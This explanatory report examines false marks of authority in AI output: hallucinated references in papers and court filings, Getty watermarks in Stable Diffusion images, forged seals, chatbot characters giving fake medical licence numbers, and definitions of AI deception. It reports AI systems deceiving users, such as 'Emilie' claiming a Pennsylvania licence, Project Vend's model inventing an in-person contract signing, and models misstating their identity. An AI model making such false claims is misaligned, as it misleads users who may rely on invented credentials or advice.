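A false-alarm rate of 2% is also optimistic. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checking tools on 104 references, 71 of which were sound. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound references. The test was small, but even the lowest rate, 20 in 71, would produce about 2,800 false alarms in the hypothetical example. Raw flags are therefore hard to interpret. For example, *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero raised 9,000 flags among 700,000 citations in submissions to one AI conference.

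In principle, one can correct for false alarms with

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example this gives the true rate, 0.14%. But someone who believed the false-alarm rate was 1.9% instead of 2% would get 0.25%, nearly twice the true rate.

### Published papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, use a similar subtraction. They searched for the titles of 111 million references and treated the share with no match before language models were widely used as their method's normal error rate. They attributed any later excess to hallucination. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedical articles), 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN (working papers in social science and law). Projecting to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932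 invented references in 2025. The method does not identify which references are fake, and it assumes that nothing else made titles harder to match after 2022.

Topaz and colleagues had earlier audited PubMed Central for *The Lancet* using a different method. They checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, looking for those whose identifier did not match the reference and whose title could not be found anywhere. Badalova and Mayr report that this audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

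Both audits show the problem growing, but their totals differ widely. Tay, of the Singapore Management University library, gives the *Lancet* audit's rate for the last quarter of 2025 as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The PubMed Central papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled had about 51 references each, so their 0.27% is equivalent to nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, about 27 times as many. The *Lancet* audit would miss any invented reference that had no identifier, while Zhao and colleagues' subtraction would also count titles that were unmatched for other reasons. The true figure probably lies between the two.

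Sakai and colleagues used software to screen 17,842 papers from three series of computational linguistics conferences. The software flagged 2,950 papers, and the researchers checked the results by hand and confirmed a hallucinated reference in 295. The number rose from 20 papers (0.28%) in 2024 to 275 (2.59%) in 2025. There may well be more, because they looked only at references that mentioned certain conferences or arXiv. These percentages are shares of papers, not of references. The 2025 papers contained about 446,000 references, so if each of the 275 had only one fake, the rate would be 0.06% of references.

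A reference to a nonexistent work doesn't prove that anyone used AI. Xu and colleagues found a 2022 security conference paper, from before ChatGPT's release, that cites a 2021 conference talk that never took place. Journals don't seem to catch many fake references, whatever their origin. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 preprints with unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

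### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom by late October (2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

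Charlotin's worldwide total includes other kinds of hallucinated content besides invented cases, and some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out any invented case that no judge wrote about. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, so we cannot calculate a rate from the total.

The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but some of the fall may come from a delay in finding decisions. The database held 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the cases now in the database for earlier years. If the quarters are based on decision dates,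 Charlotin has added more than 200 older decisions since the end of 2025, and the counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way.

The errors may also be changing. In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law, as Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle*. A lookup tool will not catch an invented quotation from a real case, because the case exists.

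## What does it mean when a generated image carries a watermark, signature or official seal?

In January 2023 the picture library Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty complained, among other things, that some generated pictures carried its watermark or that of its sister site iStock, much as in the invented *Watermark* case. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* in the High Court on 4 November 2025. To decide the watermark claim, she had to work out how the watermarks got there, what people would take them to mean, and who was responsible for them.

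### Learned watermarks and signatures

Getty puts the same translucent grey banner on every preview picture on its websites, and customers must buy a licence to get a clean copy. Stable Diffusion's training pictures came from a list of 5.85 billion web addresses with captions. Stability accepted that one English-language part of the list included about 12.3 million of Getty's pictures.

The two sides' technical experts agreed that the watermarks were a product of memorisation. A network mostly uses its weights to represent general patterns, but it can use some of them to store a particular item that appears many times in its training data. The experts cited a study that found memorisation of whole pictures when the training data held between 200 and 3,000 copies. When the same watermark appears on many different pictures, the model can learn it separately, as part of how pictures of that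 sort look. If only one picture carried the watermark, the model would memorise the two together, however many copies there were.

How often a watermark appeared therefore depended heavily on what the user typed. In July 2022 a Stability employee reported seeing one in every 20 to 25 architectural pictures. A user who wrote to Getty that October had found a prompt that put iStock's watermark on well over half the results. The phrase "vector art" often produced the watermark in early versions, presumably because iStock sells so much vector art. Stability's support staff told one customer that the model was "thinking" that it should attempt to add a watermark. This can only be a figure of speech, since the experts explained the watermarks simply by words and banners that often occurred together.

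Getty's watermark also includes the photographer's name, in smaller letters under Getty's own. In the generated versions, Getty's name was sometimes almost perfect, while the photographer's was what Stability called "a consistent fudge". This is probably because Getty's name is the same on millions of pictures, while the photographer's varies. The model learned that a short line of lettering belongs there, but not which letters, just as a language model can learn the form of a reference without learning who wrote what.

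Artists' signatures probably come out as scrawl for the same reason. Many painters and illustrators sign in a corner, each in different handwriting, and most captions don't mention the signature. A model trained on thousands of signed works can learn that paintings tend to have a few dark strokes at the lower right without learning any one name well enough to write it. Stable Diffusion also works on a compressed version of the picture, which tends to lose fine lettering. An illegible signature is therefore poor evidence that the model copied a particular artist's work, because there may be no single original. It may still suggest to a viewer that somebody painted and signed the picture. If an artist's signed pictures were common enough in the training data, the model might reproduce that signature legibly, as happened with Getty's watermark.

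### Which versions did it

Stability admitted that its models could produce the watermarks but disputed that anyone in the United Kingdom had seen one in ordinary use. Smith considered each version of the model separately. She gave no weight to most of the images Getty had generated for the trial, because the prompts were Getty's own captions or imitations of them, and there was no evidence that ordinary users of Stable Diffusion wrote such prompts. In the table, "yes" means that at least one user in the United Kingdom had probably seen the watermark.

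| Version | Getty Images watermark | iStock watermark | Trade mark infringement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.4 (2022) | Yes | Yes | iStock only |
| 2.0 and 2.1 (2022) | Yes | No evidence | Getty Images only |
| XL and 1.6 (2023) | No evidence | No evidence | None |

Getty's team tried 2,600 times to make the two later models produce a watermark and failed, although four watermarks appeared in a separate set of experiments. Smith inferred that Stability had by then removed enough watermarked pictures from the training data.

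Nobody measured how common the watermarks were. Stability ran 1,000 prompts from real users through four versions, making 4,000 pictures with each, and found no watermarks. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3% of prompts, and both experts thought that the prompts, which leaned towards art, would understate the problem. Users of DreamStudio, Stability's own website, had made some 170 million pictures by October 2022, so even a rate of one in 10,000 would have meant 17,000 pictures with watermarks. Stability held more than 243 million pictures made by DreamStudio users, which might have shown how common watermarks were. Its lawyers said that handing them over would be disproportionate, and Getty did not press for them.

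### What the average consumer would think

In trade mark cases, courts consider how a sign would strike the "average consumer", a legal standard representing people who are reasonably well informed and reasonably careful. A court can find confusion even if most people would not be confused, as long as a significant proportion would be.

Smith distinguished users by how they accessed the model. Most of those who downloaded it, or connected to it through their own software, would know that watermarks came from the training data. These users were unlikely to think that Getty had supplied the picture, but a significant proportion would think that Getty and Stability were connected, for instance because Getty had licensed its pictures for training. DreamStudio required no technical knowledge, and a significant proportion of its users might think either that the companies were connected in this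 way or that Getty had supplied the picture.

Stability argued that its branding appeared throughout the website, that users would expect to see a real partnership shown there rather than inside the picture, and that the photographer's garbled name would show that the watermark was not genuine. Smith thought that many people would not notice the name, or would think nothing of it. Stability also pointed out that everyone knows a library's watermark is there to make a picture unusable until someone pays. She replied that this made matters worse, since a user who knows this may take the watermark to mean that Getty has rights in the picture.

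There was little direct evidence that anyone had drawn these conclusions. The best evidence was the October 2022 message asking Getty whether the pictures were legal to use and how Stable Diffusion licensed material from Getty. When told that the companies had no affiliation, the writer replied, "I kind of assumed as much". Stability took this to mean that the watermark had misled nobody. Smith disagreed because the writer had been unsure enough to ask, and she found that the message matched her own impression. Neither side produced a survey of users. Her finding is a reasoned judgment about a legal standard, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a measurement of what people believe.

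A user who sees a Getty watermark on a generated image can still reasonably infer that Getty has a licensing arrangement with the model's developer, since such arrangements exist between other companies. Getty has offered its own image generator, trained on licensed pictures, since 2023. Gould (2026), in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, reports that Getty announced a licensing deal with OpenAI in June 2026.

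The user in *Watermark* asked a generator for a footballer in the rain and knows that no one photographed the scene, so any false belief the watermark causes is more likely to be about licensing than about whether the scene took place. Someone who later sees the picture without knowing where it came from could easily be misled about both.

### Why the developer answered for it

A company infringes a trade mark only if the company itself uses the sign, and use requires "active behaviour" and direct or indirect control. European courts had held that Google does not use a trade mark when advertisers bid on it as a search keyword, and that Amazon does not use one merely by storing a seller's perfume. Stability said that it likewise had not used the marks, because it supplied a tool and users decided what to make with it.

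Hany Farid, Getty's expert, compared Stable Diffusion with Photoshop. Someone painting in Photoshop places every pixel and has complete control. Someone using Stable Diffusion controls the request, and a more detailed request gives more control, but "at some point I push a button and I lose control". Stability's barrister conceded that "complete control" overstated what users had. Stability also undermined its argument that users were responsible by insisting that nobody wants a watermark on their picture. It is hard to hold users responsible for something they didn't request, didn't want and couldn't foresee. Smith held that the watermark was Stability's commercial communication because the company had trained the later versions, chosen their data and offered the service to the public. Trade mark infringement doesn't require an intention to mislead, so she did not have to decide whether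 anyone, or anything, had intended the watermark to convey a message.

Smith described Getty's success as "historic and extremely limited in scope". It rested on three example pictures. Two had iStock watermarks that she considered identical to the registered trade mark. The third, a Japanese temple garden, had a Getty watermark that appeared to read "imaiges". Because this was only similar to the trade mark, Getty also had to show a likelihood of confusion. A more garbled watermark, or one on an obviously botched picture, might well have failed. Smith could not say how many other pictures like these existed, and she refused to award additional damages. Stability was also not liable for copies of the first versions of the model that a university research group had released on its own pages.

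Getty's remaining copyright claim, that the model itself was an infringing copy of its pictures, failed because the model does not store them. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on that question on 16 December, in a further High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings, which she thought had no real prospect of being overturned. By then Stability had retired all the models concerned. The law firm Pinsent Masons announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026 in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Because Getty's appeal is about copyright, the court will have no occasion to reconsider what a watermark means to a user.

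### Marks made on request

Smith's reasoning depends on the watermark being unwanted. She remarked that users might see themselves as responsible for a picture if they had deliberately generated it, and Getty had agreed not to rely on prompts that named its trade marks. She also declined to find that watermarked pictures would reach people other than the user, because users throw spoiled pictures away. A requested seal, by contrast, is often the reason a picture is worth keeping and showing to someone else.

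In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) used several publicly available image generators, including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Nano-Banana, to make identity documents and inspected them as a document examiner would. The models imitated the general look of the documents but did not reproduce their structure or the features that examiners rely on. Vinogradov concluded that people may overestimate the risk of forgeries good enough to survive forensic inspection. The study is qualitative, so it gives no success rate and does not rank the models.

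That study applied a demanding standard. Real identity documents are made of secure paper or polycarbonate, with laser engraving and inks that glitter under ordinary light, and each process leaves its own fine texture. Vinogradov points out that most people have never learned to look for these details. They have seen thousands of faces and can often tell when one is wrong, but they rarely study a passport up close. A hotel receptionist may therefore miss a flaw that is obvious to an examiner.

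Some of these flaws are likely to last longer than others. A newer model could get lettering and layout right, so a result from January 2026 could quickly go out of date on those points. A picture will never have a hologram that someone can tilt under a lamp, but many identity checks are now done online from a photograph, where a forger needs only a convincing picture of a hologram.

A fake document that passes an identity check is not, by itself, evidence of what an image generator can do. According to news reports, fake documents from an underground service that claims to use neural networks have passed checks at financial companies. Vinogradov doubts the service's claim and thinks it more plausible that such services fill in templates taken from real documents and use AI for minor parts such as the portrait. Files from a similar service contained traces of ordinary editing software.

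The invented *Letter* is much easier to pass off as real than a fake passport. A town housing office's letter may have no security features, and its recipient has probably never seen the genuine seal, so a plausible stamp may be all that anyone would look for. The failures that Vinogradov found in identity documents hardly matter for a letter like this.

### Who deceives whom

The person who requested the letter knows that the housing office didn't write it, so the seal doesn't deceive them about that. If they send it to a school as proof of address, they deceive the school in the ordinary sense. The image model's role resembles that of an engraver who takes an order without asking what it is for. The same image would deceive nobody if the person wanted it as a film prop.

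The picture can also end up somewhere the user did not plan. Suppose the film-maker's assistant finds the letter in a shared folder, takes it for a real one and files it with the production's tenancy papers. The assistant and anyone who later relies on the file are mistaken, but nobody has lied. The user did not intend the mistake, the assistant was sincere, and the model had no information about where the picture would go. The false belief comes entirely from what a seal conventionally means.

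A requested mark is not wholly the user's doing, though. The user in *Letter* asked for "the official seal" and left the model to supply a coat of arms, a typeface and perhaps a reference number or an officer's signature. The user knows that the letter is false but may not know that these details are. If they assume that the coat of arms is really the town's, they too hold a false belief, though a smaller one. Farid's point about Photoshop still applies, since the user chose to have a seal but not what went into it.

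### Signed data and drawn badges

The marks discussed so far are purely visual, so an image model can learn to reproduce them. Signed provenance data, such as a Content Credential, is different because each file needs its own signature, made with a private key. A model trained on a million valid signatures could learn their exact length and format, but it would still not have the key. With one common type of 256-bit key, a random string has roughly a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of passing as a valid signature. A genuine signature copied from another file would also fail, because the hash would not match the new file.

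A model can draw a "verified" badge without a key, since it can learn the badge in the same way as Getty's banner. The application displays the genuine badge outside the picture, while a drawn badge is part of the picture and does nothing when clicked. In a screenshot the two may look identical. Stability's argument about branding relied on people noticing whether a sign is inside the picture or in the page around it, and Smith did not think they could be counted on to notice. If she was right, a drawn badge could mislead people the real system was built to protect.

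A valid signature doesn't guarantee that an image's description is true or that the scene it shows was real. The holder of the key can sign a false description, and a camera that signs its photographs will sign a photograph of a screen showing a generated picture.

Hidden watermarks are another kind of provenance mark. Google's SynthID, for example, changes a picture's pixels too slightly for people to see, but a matching detector can find the changes. Because the watermark is in the pixels, it can survive cropping or compression that would strip out attached data. Unlike the banner in *Watermark*, it comes from the developer and is normally true.

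If the detector finds a SynthID watermark, a tool that applies SynthID probably made or edited at least part of the picture. The watermark does not show who asked for the picture, which part the tool changed, or whether what it depicts happened. A genuine photograph retouched with such a tool may carry the watermark too. If the detector finds nothing, the picture may be a photograph, it may come from a generator that adds no hidden watermark, or later editing may have damaged the signal. The detector may well identify the picture of the housing office's letter as AI-generated, but the school would have to think of running it, and has little reason to when it receives a printed copy in an envelope.

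## Who is speaking when a chatbot gives a licence number or signs a name?

### The complaint about "Emilie"

The user in *Doctor* asked a chatbot to play a physician, then asked a question that may not have been part of the role-play. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies over a similar exchange on its platform, Character.AI, where people create chatbot characters and talk to them. The details below are allegations from the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

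According to the complaint, a state investigator opened a free account, created a character to use in chats, and searched for "psychiatry". From many results he chose "Emilie", whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication would help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered with the UK's medical regulator. He then asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania. It said it was, mentioned a stint in Philadelphia, and gave the licence number PS306189. The state says this is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number.

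Emilie had about 45,500 user interactions by 17 April 2026. The complaint does not define an interaction. If each message counts as one, far fewer than 45,500 people may have used the character. The complaint's account of the conversation does not identify who wrote Emilie's profile, though another part states that users have created more than 18 million characters. The investigator was gathering evidence, so the exchange shows what the chatbot would produce but not whether anyone believed it.

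Pennsylvania relies on its Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone to practise medicine, or attempt to offer to, without a valid licence. The board can ask a court to stop the practice without showing that it injured any particular person. The complaint, as Brown points out in *No AI Law, No Problem*, does not depend on any new law about AI. The passage it quotes from the Act doesn't mention belief or intention, so a court could find for the state without deciding whether the licence number deceived anyone. But the court would have to decide whether a company practises medicine when one of its chatbots talks like a doctor. The state argues that the company does so by "allowing" a character that claims to be a licensed doctor to talk to the public.

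The company declined to comment on the lawsuit, but a spokesperson said that Character.AI carried disclaimers before the suit, warning that its characters are not real and "should be treated as fiction" (White, *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*, Spotlight PA).

Pennsylvania's Shapiro Administration said it was seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continued. No court seems to have ruled on the complaint yet. Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, may soon have a new owner. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court their conditions for any buyer, including the removal of characters that claim to be doctors, therapists or attorneys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Rijo found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data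 conditions* (2026) that the standard sale contract for bidders contained none of the states' nine conditions. On 2 December the company named a winning bidder, which is to keep the platform running. Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026) gives 7 and 8 December as the dates of the sale hearing.

### Five more sites

In June 2026 Spotlight PA ran a similar test on other platforms (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). The newsroom gave ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to have a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave a false number. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini made no such claim under the same circumstances.

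Some of the five results are weaker evidence than others, because in those cases the reporter had created the doctor. Replika and Nomi require users to make their own characters. The reporter's Replika character at first said that it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A user who does this knows that they invented the doctor. On Talkie, by contrast, "Dr. Jenna", whose licence number was "12345", already existed and had more than 37,000 "connectors".

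White does not say how many times the reporter tried each site, so the test shows that these products can produce false licence numbers, but not how often they do.

### The role-play defence

A novelist who gives a fictional surgeon a licence number is not claiming to be a surgeon. By the same reasoning, Emilie is the one claiming to be licensed, and neither the model nor the company has said anything false. Kindroid made a version of this defence to Spotlight PA, saying that its model produces plausible output to match the role, cannot look anything up in the medical board's register, and would invent a case citation in the same way. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but the comparison with case citations is less reassuring than Kindroid may have intended, since judges keep finding invented ones in court filings.

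The defence is strongest when the user is knowingly taking part in the fiction. Someone writing a hospital drama may want a psychiatrist with a convincing past, and a licence number from that character deceives nobody. The profile text "You are her patient" supports this reading because it gives the user a part to play too. The company could also argue that the investigator was playing a character, so both sides of the conversation were make-believe.

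But a user can play the patient and also be ill. The user in *Doctor*, for example, has a real rash, and any advice will apply to it. Nobody has published figures on how many of Emilie's users were playing and how many wanted help, and we can't work that out from the number of interactions. The physician Jennifer Kraschnewski gave Spotlight PA her informed opinion that people often take their symptoms to AI models much as they would to a search engine. She was not convinced that the disclaimers got through to them.

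A chatbot's specific answers can also undermine a general disclaimer that everything it says is fiction. A user who asks "Are you licensed?" may be trying to find out whether the disclaimer applies to this character, and the reply "I actually am licensed in PA" implies that it doesn't. The question is hard for the model to interpret because it could equally be a line in the story. Staying in the role when the user is sincere is the more serious mistake, because somebody may take medical advice from a doctor who doesn't exist, whereas stepping out of the role unnecessarily only spoils a scene for a moment.

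A statement that includes a specific, checkable number can still be part of a story, because fiction is full of specific details about real places. Sherlock Holmes, for example, has a street address in London. The purpose of the detail matters more. In a story, "yes, I'm licensed" would usually be enough, whereas a careful person outside the story would ask for the number to look the doctor up. Giving a number does offer the user a way to discover that the claim is false, which a liar would normally avoid, but a user who takes the existence of a number as sufficient proof will never check it.

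The role-play defence is therefore strong when a user has told a Replika character to be a doctor, and weak when a stranger with real symptoms finds Emilie through a search and asks about her licence. A company that offers the same character to both can't answer the stranger's complaint by saying that the other user knew it was role-play.

### Is there anyone behind the role?

An actor who plays a doctor knows that they are not one. The role-play defence compares a language model to such an actor, but researchers disagree about whether the comparison fits. In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung distinguish three accounts of role-play and contrast them with a fourth view, on which the model merely repeats patterns of words. The four views imply different answers about who, if anyone, is claiming to hold the licence in Emilie's case.

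| Account | What the model does | Whose claim "I am licensed" is |
|---|---|---|
| Parrot | Repeats patterns of words without meaning anything by them | Nobody's |
| Simulator | Plays characters, and does nothing else | Emilie's alone |
| Persona selection | Simulates characters, mostly an assistant that post-training has shaped | Emilie's, possibly with the assistant playing her |
| Situational role-play | Plays a part in some conversations and acts on its own beliefs and aims in others | Emilie's if the model is playing, otherwise the model's |

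The simulator account, from Shanahan and colleagues, gives Character Technologies no special excuse for Emilie's licence number, although it looks like the account most helpful to the company. If the model only ever plays characters, then the polite assistant that declines to diagnose a rash is a character too, and role-play doesn't distinguish the licence number from anything else a chatbot writes. The excuse "it was only playing" requires that the model is sometimes not playing. Only situational role-play and some versions of persona selection clearly allow for that.

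Berger and Dung also explain why it might matter whether the model is playing a role on purpose. In their example, researchers tell a model that it is a secret agent with a reason to deceive the president, and it addresses its lies to "Mr. President". The target of the deception is a fictional character, human observers can easily see that the scenario is fiction, and a user can end it by stepping out of the scenario. Emilie fits this description less well. Her patient is supposed to be fictional, but the person typing may be a real patient, and the question "Are you licensed in Pennsylvania?" did not make her drop the role.

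That failure to stop is weaker evidence than it looks. Berger and Dung point out that if a model deceives because it is following instructions, it should stop once the user clearly tells it to be honest. A question about a licence is not such an instruction. A better test would be to write, "I have stopped role-playing. I am ill, and I need to know whether a human doctor is answering me." Neither the complaint nor Spotlight PA's article reports that anyone tried this. The Replika character's behaviour does suggest that it was following instructions, since it declined to give advice until the reporter told it that it was a doctor. But Berger and Dung warn that role-play can explain honesty and deception equally well, depending on which character we assume the model is playing. On that reading, the Replika model switched from playing a cautious companion to playing a doctor.

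### Who answers for the claim

Even if nobody is behind the role a chatbot plays, the user may want someone to be responsible for its answer. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that assertions create obligations to particular people. Someone who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes that friend the truth, and an apology or an excuse if it turns out to be closed. Several philosophers treat a chatbot as a proxy for its owner, so the company would owe the apology. Löhr thinks this view fails. He thinks we can't make sense of conversations with chatbots without holding the chatbot itself to what it says, although it does not seem capable of bearing responsibility. Either chatbots do not really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility, and he prefers the second option.

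The gap seems narrower for licence numbers than for chatbot statements in general. People usually excuse a company for what a learning system does if the company could neither foresee nor control it. After Pennsylvania's lawsuit, any operator can foresee that a character described as a doctor might claim to have a licence. The results for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest that operators can do a good deal to prevent such claims. A company may well owe its users that precaution even if it isn't the one saying "I am licensed".

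An earlier case against Character Technologies raised the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued after the death of her 14-year-old son, and the company argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. But she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. This argument is useful to a company that doesn't want to be the speaker, since listeners can have rights even if nobody has settled who is speaking. Moen (2026) records in *ai chatbot lawsuits* that the parties settled and the case ended in October 2026, before the court decided whether the output was speech.

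### Laws about professional claims

Legislators can specify who must comply with a rule without deciding whether a chatbot's words belong to the model or the character. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, applies the state's rules against falsely implying a health care licence to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that does so.

Other states regulate the service instead of the claim to hold a licence. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A ban on AI therapy could apply to a chatbot that offers counselling and never mentions a licence, but it might not cover the physician in *Doctor*, who is treating a rash.

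A third approach is to require chatbots to remind users frequently that they are not talking to a person. Pennsylvania's Senate passed a bill to require this in March 2026, but the state's House of Representatives had not voted on it by June. Such a reminder would contradict a chatbot's claim to hold a medical licence more directly than a general label about fiction does, because only people can hold one.

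### Signed letters

When a chatbot drafts a letter for Maria Lopez and ends it with her name, it has not signed anything, because only a human being can be a signatory under European law. The name is only a suggestion until she adopts it by sending the letter, and it is then her signature even if she hasn't read the letter. The recipient may wrongly assume that she wrote every word, but people have long signed letters that their assistants wrote.

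The situation changes when an AI agent has email access and sends the letter itself. If it signs as Maria Lopez without her permission, nobody has adopted the text as their own, and the signature is false. The role-play defence hardly applies here, because the recipient didn't choose a character, has seen no disclaimer, and has no reason to think that a letter from the accounts department is part of a story.

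Documented cases of this are scarce, and nobody seems to have counted how often it happens. The nearest well-described episode comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. The model claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon, to sign a contract in person. It later told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody had asked it to play a human, and its instructions described it as a digital agent. Anthropic could not fully explain the episode. The model told people who were trying to do business with it about a signing that never took place, though it did not forge a signature.

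### Human review and model names

A notice that an expert has checked a text is also a mark of authority, and publishers usually add it themselves. In November 2022 the technology site CNET began publishing articles written with an AI tool, under a notice that its staff had reviewed and fact-checked them. In January 2023, after the practice had drawn public attention, CNET issued corrections to 41 of the 77 articles, as The Verge reported in *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI-written stories* (2023). Editors may have read every article, so the notice was not necessarily false, but the review was less thorough than a reader would have assumed. CNET was clearly the speaker, because it wrote the notice and put it on its own pages. A chatbot that adds "our medical team has reviewed this answer" without being told to would raise the same problem as Emilie's licence number, but there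 is little evidence on how often models do this.

The evidence is better on models that misstate which model they are. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 language models and found that about a quarter misrepresented their identity or origin. They compared the models' outputs and concluded that the cause was hallucination rather than one model copying another. This is plausible, because a model can only learn its name in training or read it in the operator's instructions, and the web is full of text in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT. Models have changed a great deal since 2024, so the proportion may be quite different now.

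Some apparent cases of false identity are only ambiguous. Löhr describes Replika as an app that uses a GPT model. If a user asks its name and it answers "Replika", that is true of the product but false of the model inside it. The answer is enough for a user who wants a name for a companion, but not for one who wants to know which company's model is processing their medical history. If an operator instructs the model to name a different developer, the operator has lied, whether or not the model also lied. The user will struggle to discover this, because there is no register of model names like the medical board's register, and asking the chatbot again only produces more text from the same source.

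## Does deception require an intention to mislead?

Pennsylvania's lawsuit over "Emilie" does not depend on what anyone intended, and neither did Getty's claim about watermarks. But in ordinary speech, people who call something deceptive usually mean that somebody was trying to mislead. Under an intent-based definition, a false mark deceives only if whoever produced it aimed to cause a false belief. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a language model can have such an aim, and about what would be evidence of one.

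### The traditional definition

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Edwin Mahon gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. On this definition, an attempt that fools nobody is not deception. Someone who causes a false belief unintentionally, or who believes it themselves, does not deceive either.

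Deceiving someone doesn't require a statement, so a seal or a watermark can deceive just as a sentence can. A genuine credential can too, as when an academic books a hotel room as "Dr." hoping to be taken for a wealthy physician.

Language models often cause false beliefs, so the dispute is about the other two conditions. Mahon illustrates them with two examples. In the first, Steffi tells Paul that there is no philosophy talk on Friday, which she wrongly believes. In the second, she correctly tells him about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and he assumes that it is about C. S. Lewis. Paul ends up with a false belief both times. Some philosophers say that Steffi has deceived him, but many others say that she has only misled him, because she didn't mean to give him a false belief.

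The traditional definition may be too strict in requiring the deceiver to believe that the claim is false. In another of Mahon's examples, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. The philosopher Thomas Carson counts this as deception, and his definition requires only that the deceiver does not believe the claim is true. Mahon is not convinced that the change is necessary, but it matters for *Reference*, in which a chatbot backs its advice on magnesium with an article that does not exist. Like Michael, the chatbot may have no view about whether its claim is true. If so, the traditional definition would rule out deception, while Carson's would make the answer depend on whether the chatbot intended the user to believe that the article exists.

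### Reading intention from behaviour

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, adapt Carson's definition so that researchers could apply it to an AI system without settling whether the system has a mind. They define belief and intention by how an agent acts and would have acted in other circumstances. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knows the claim is true, and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have decided differently had the effect already been achieved. It deceives a target if it intends to bring about the target's decision and the target has a false belief that the agent does not share.

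Their main example is a game between a defender, who is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and an attacker, who cannot see which. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets two points for avoiding an attack and one for doing what suits its strength, which means defending if strong and retreating if weak. Suppose the attacker attacks anyone who retreats and nobody else. A weak defender then scores

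retreat: 0 + 1 = 1

defend: 2 + 0 = 2

so it defends, and the attacker takes it for a strong one and leaves it alone. If the attacker had never been going to attack, the weak defender could have retreated and scored three. Its reason for defending was therefore to prevent the attack, and it did so through the attacker's false belief in its strength. That is deception.

Two other examples show what the definition excludes. In the first, a submarine crew honestly reports the location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the crew of a second submarine gets the location wrong. This is not deception, because the first crew did not intend the false belief. In the second, a tennis umpire who sees the ball accurately 99% of the time calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire believed the call, so has not deceived anyone either.

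### Would the chatbot have cited the article anyway?

To apply the belief test to *Reference*, we ask what the chatbot would have done had it known that the article did not exist. It counts as believing in the article if it would have left the reference out, which would put it in the same position as the umpire, but not if it would have cited the article anyway. Current chatbots would probably drop a reference if the user told them it was invented, which suggests that the false reference was an error. But telling a chatbot this also tells it what the user wants, so its response would not settle the question.

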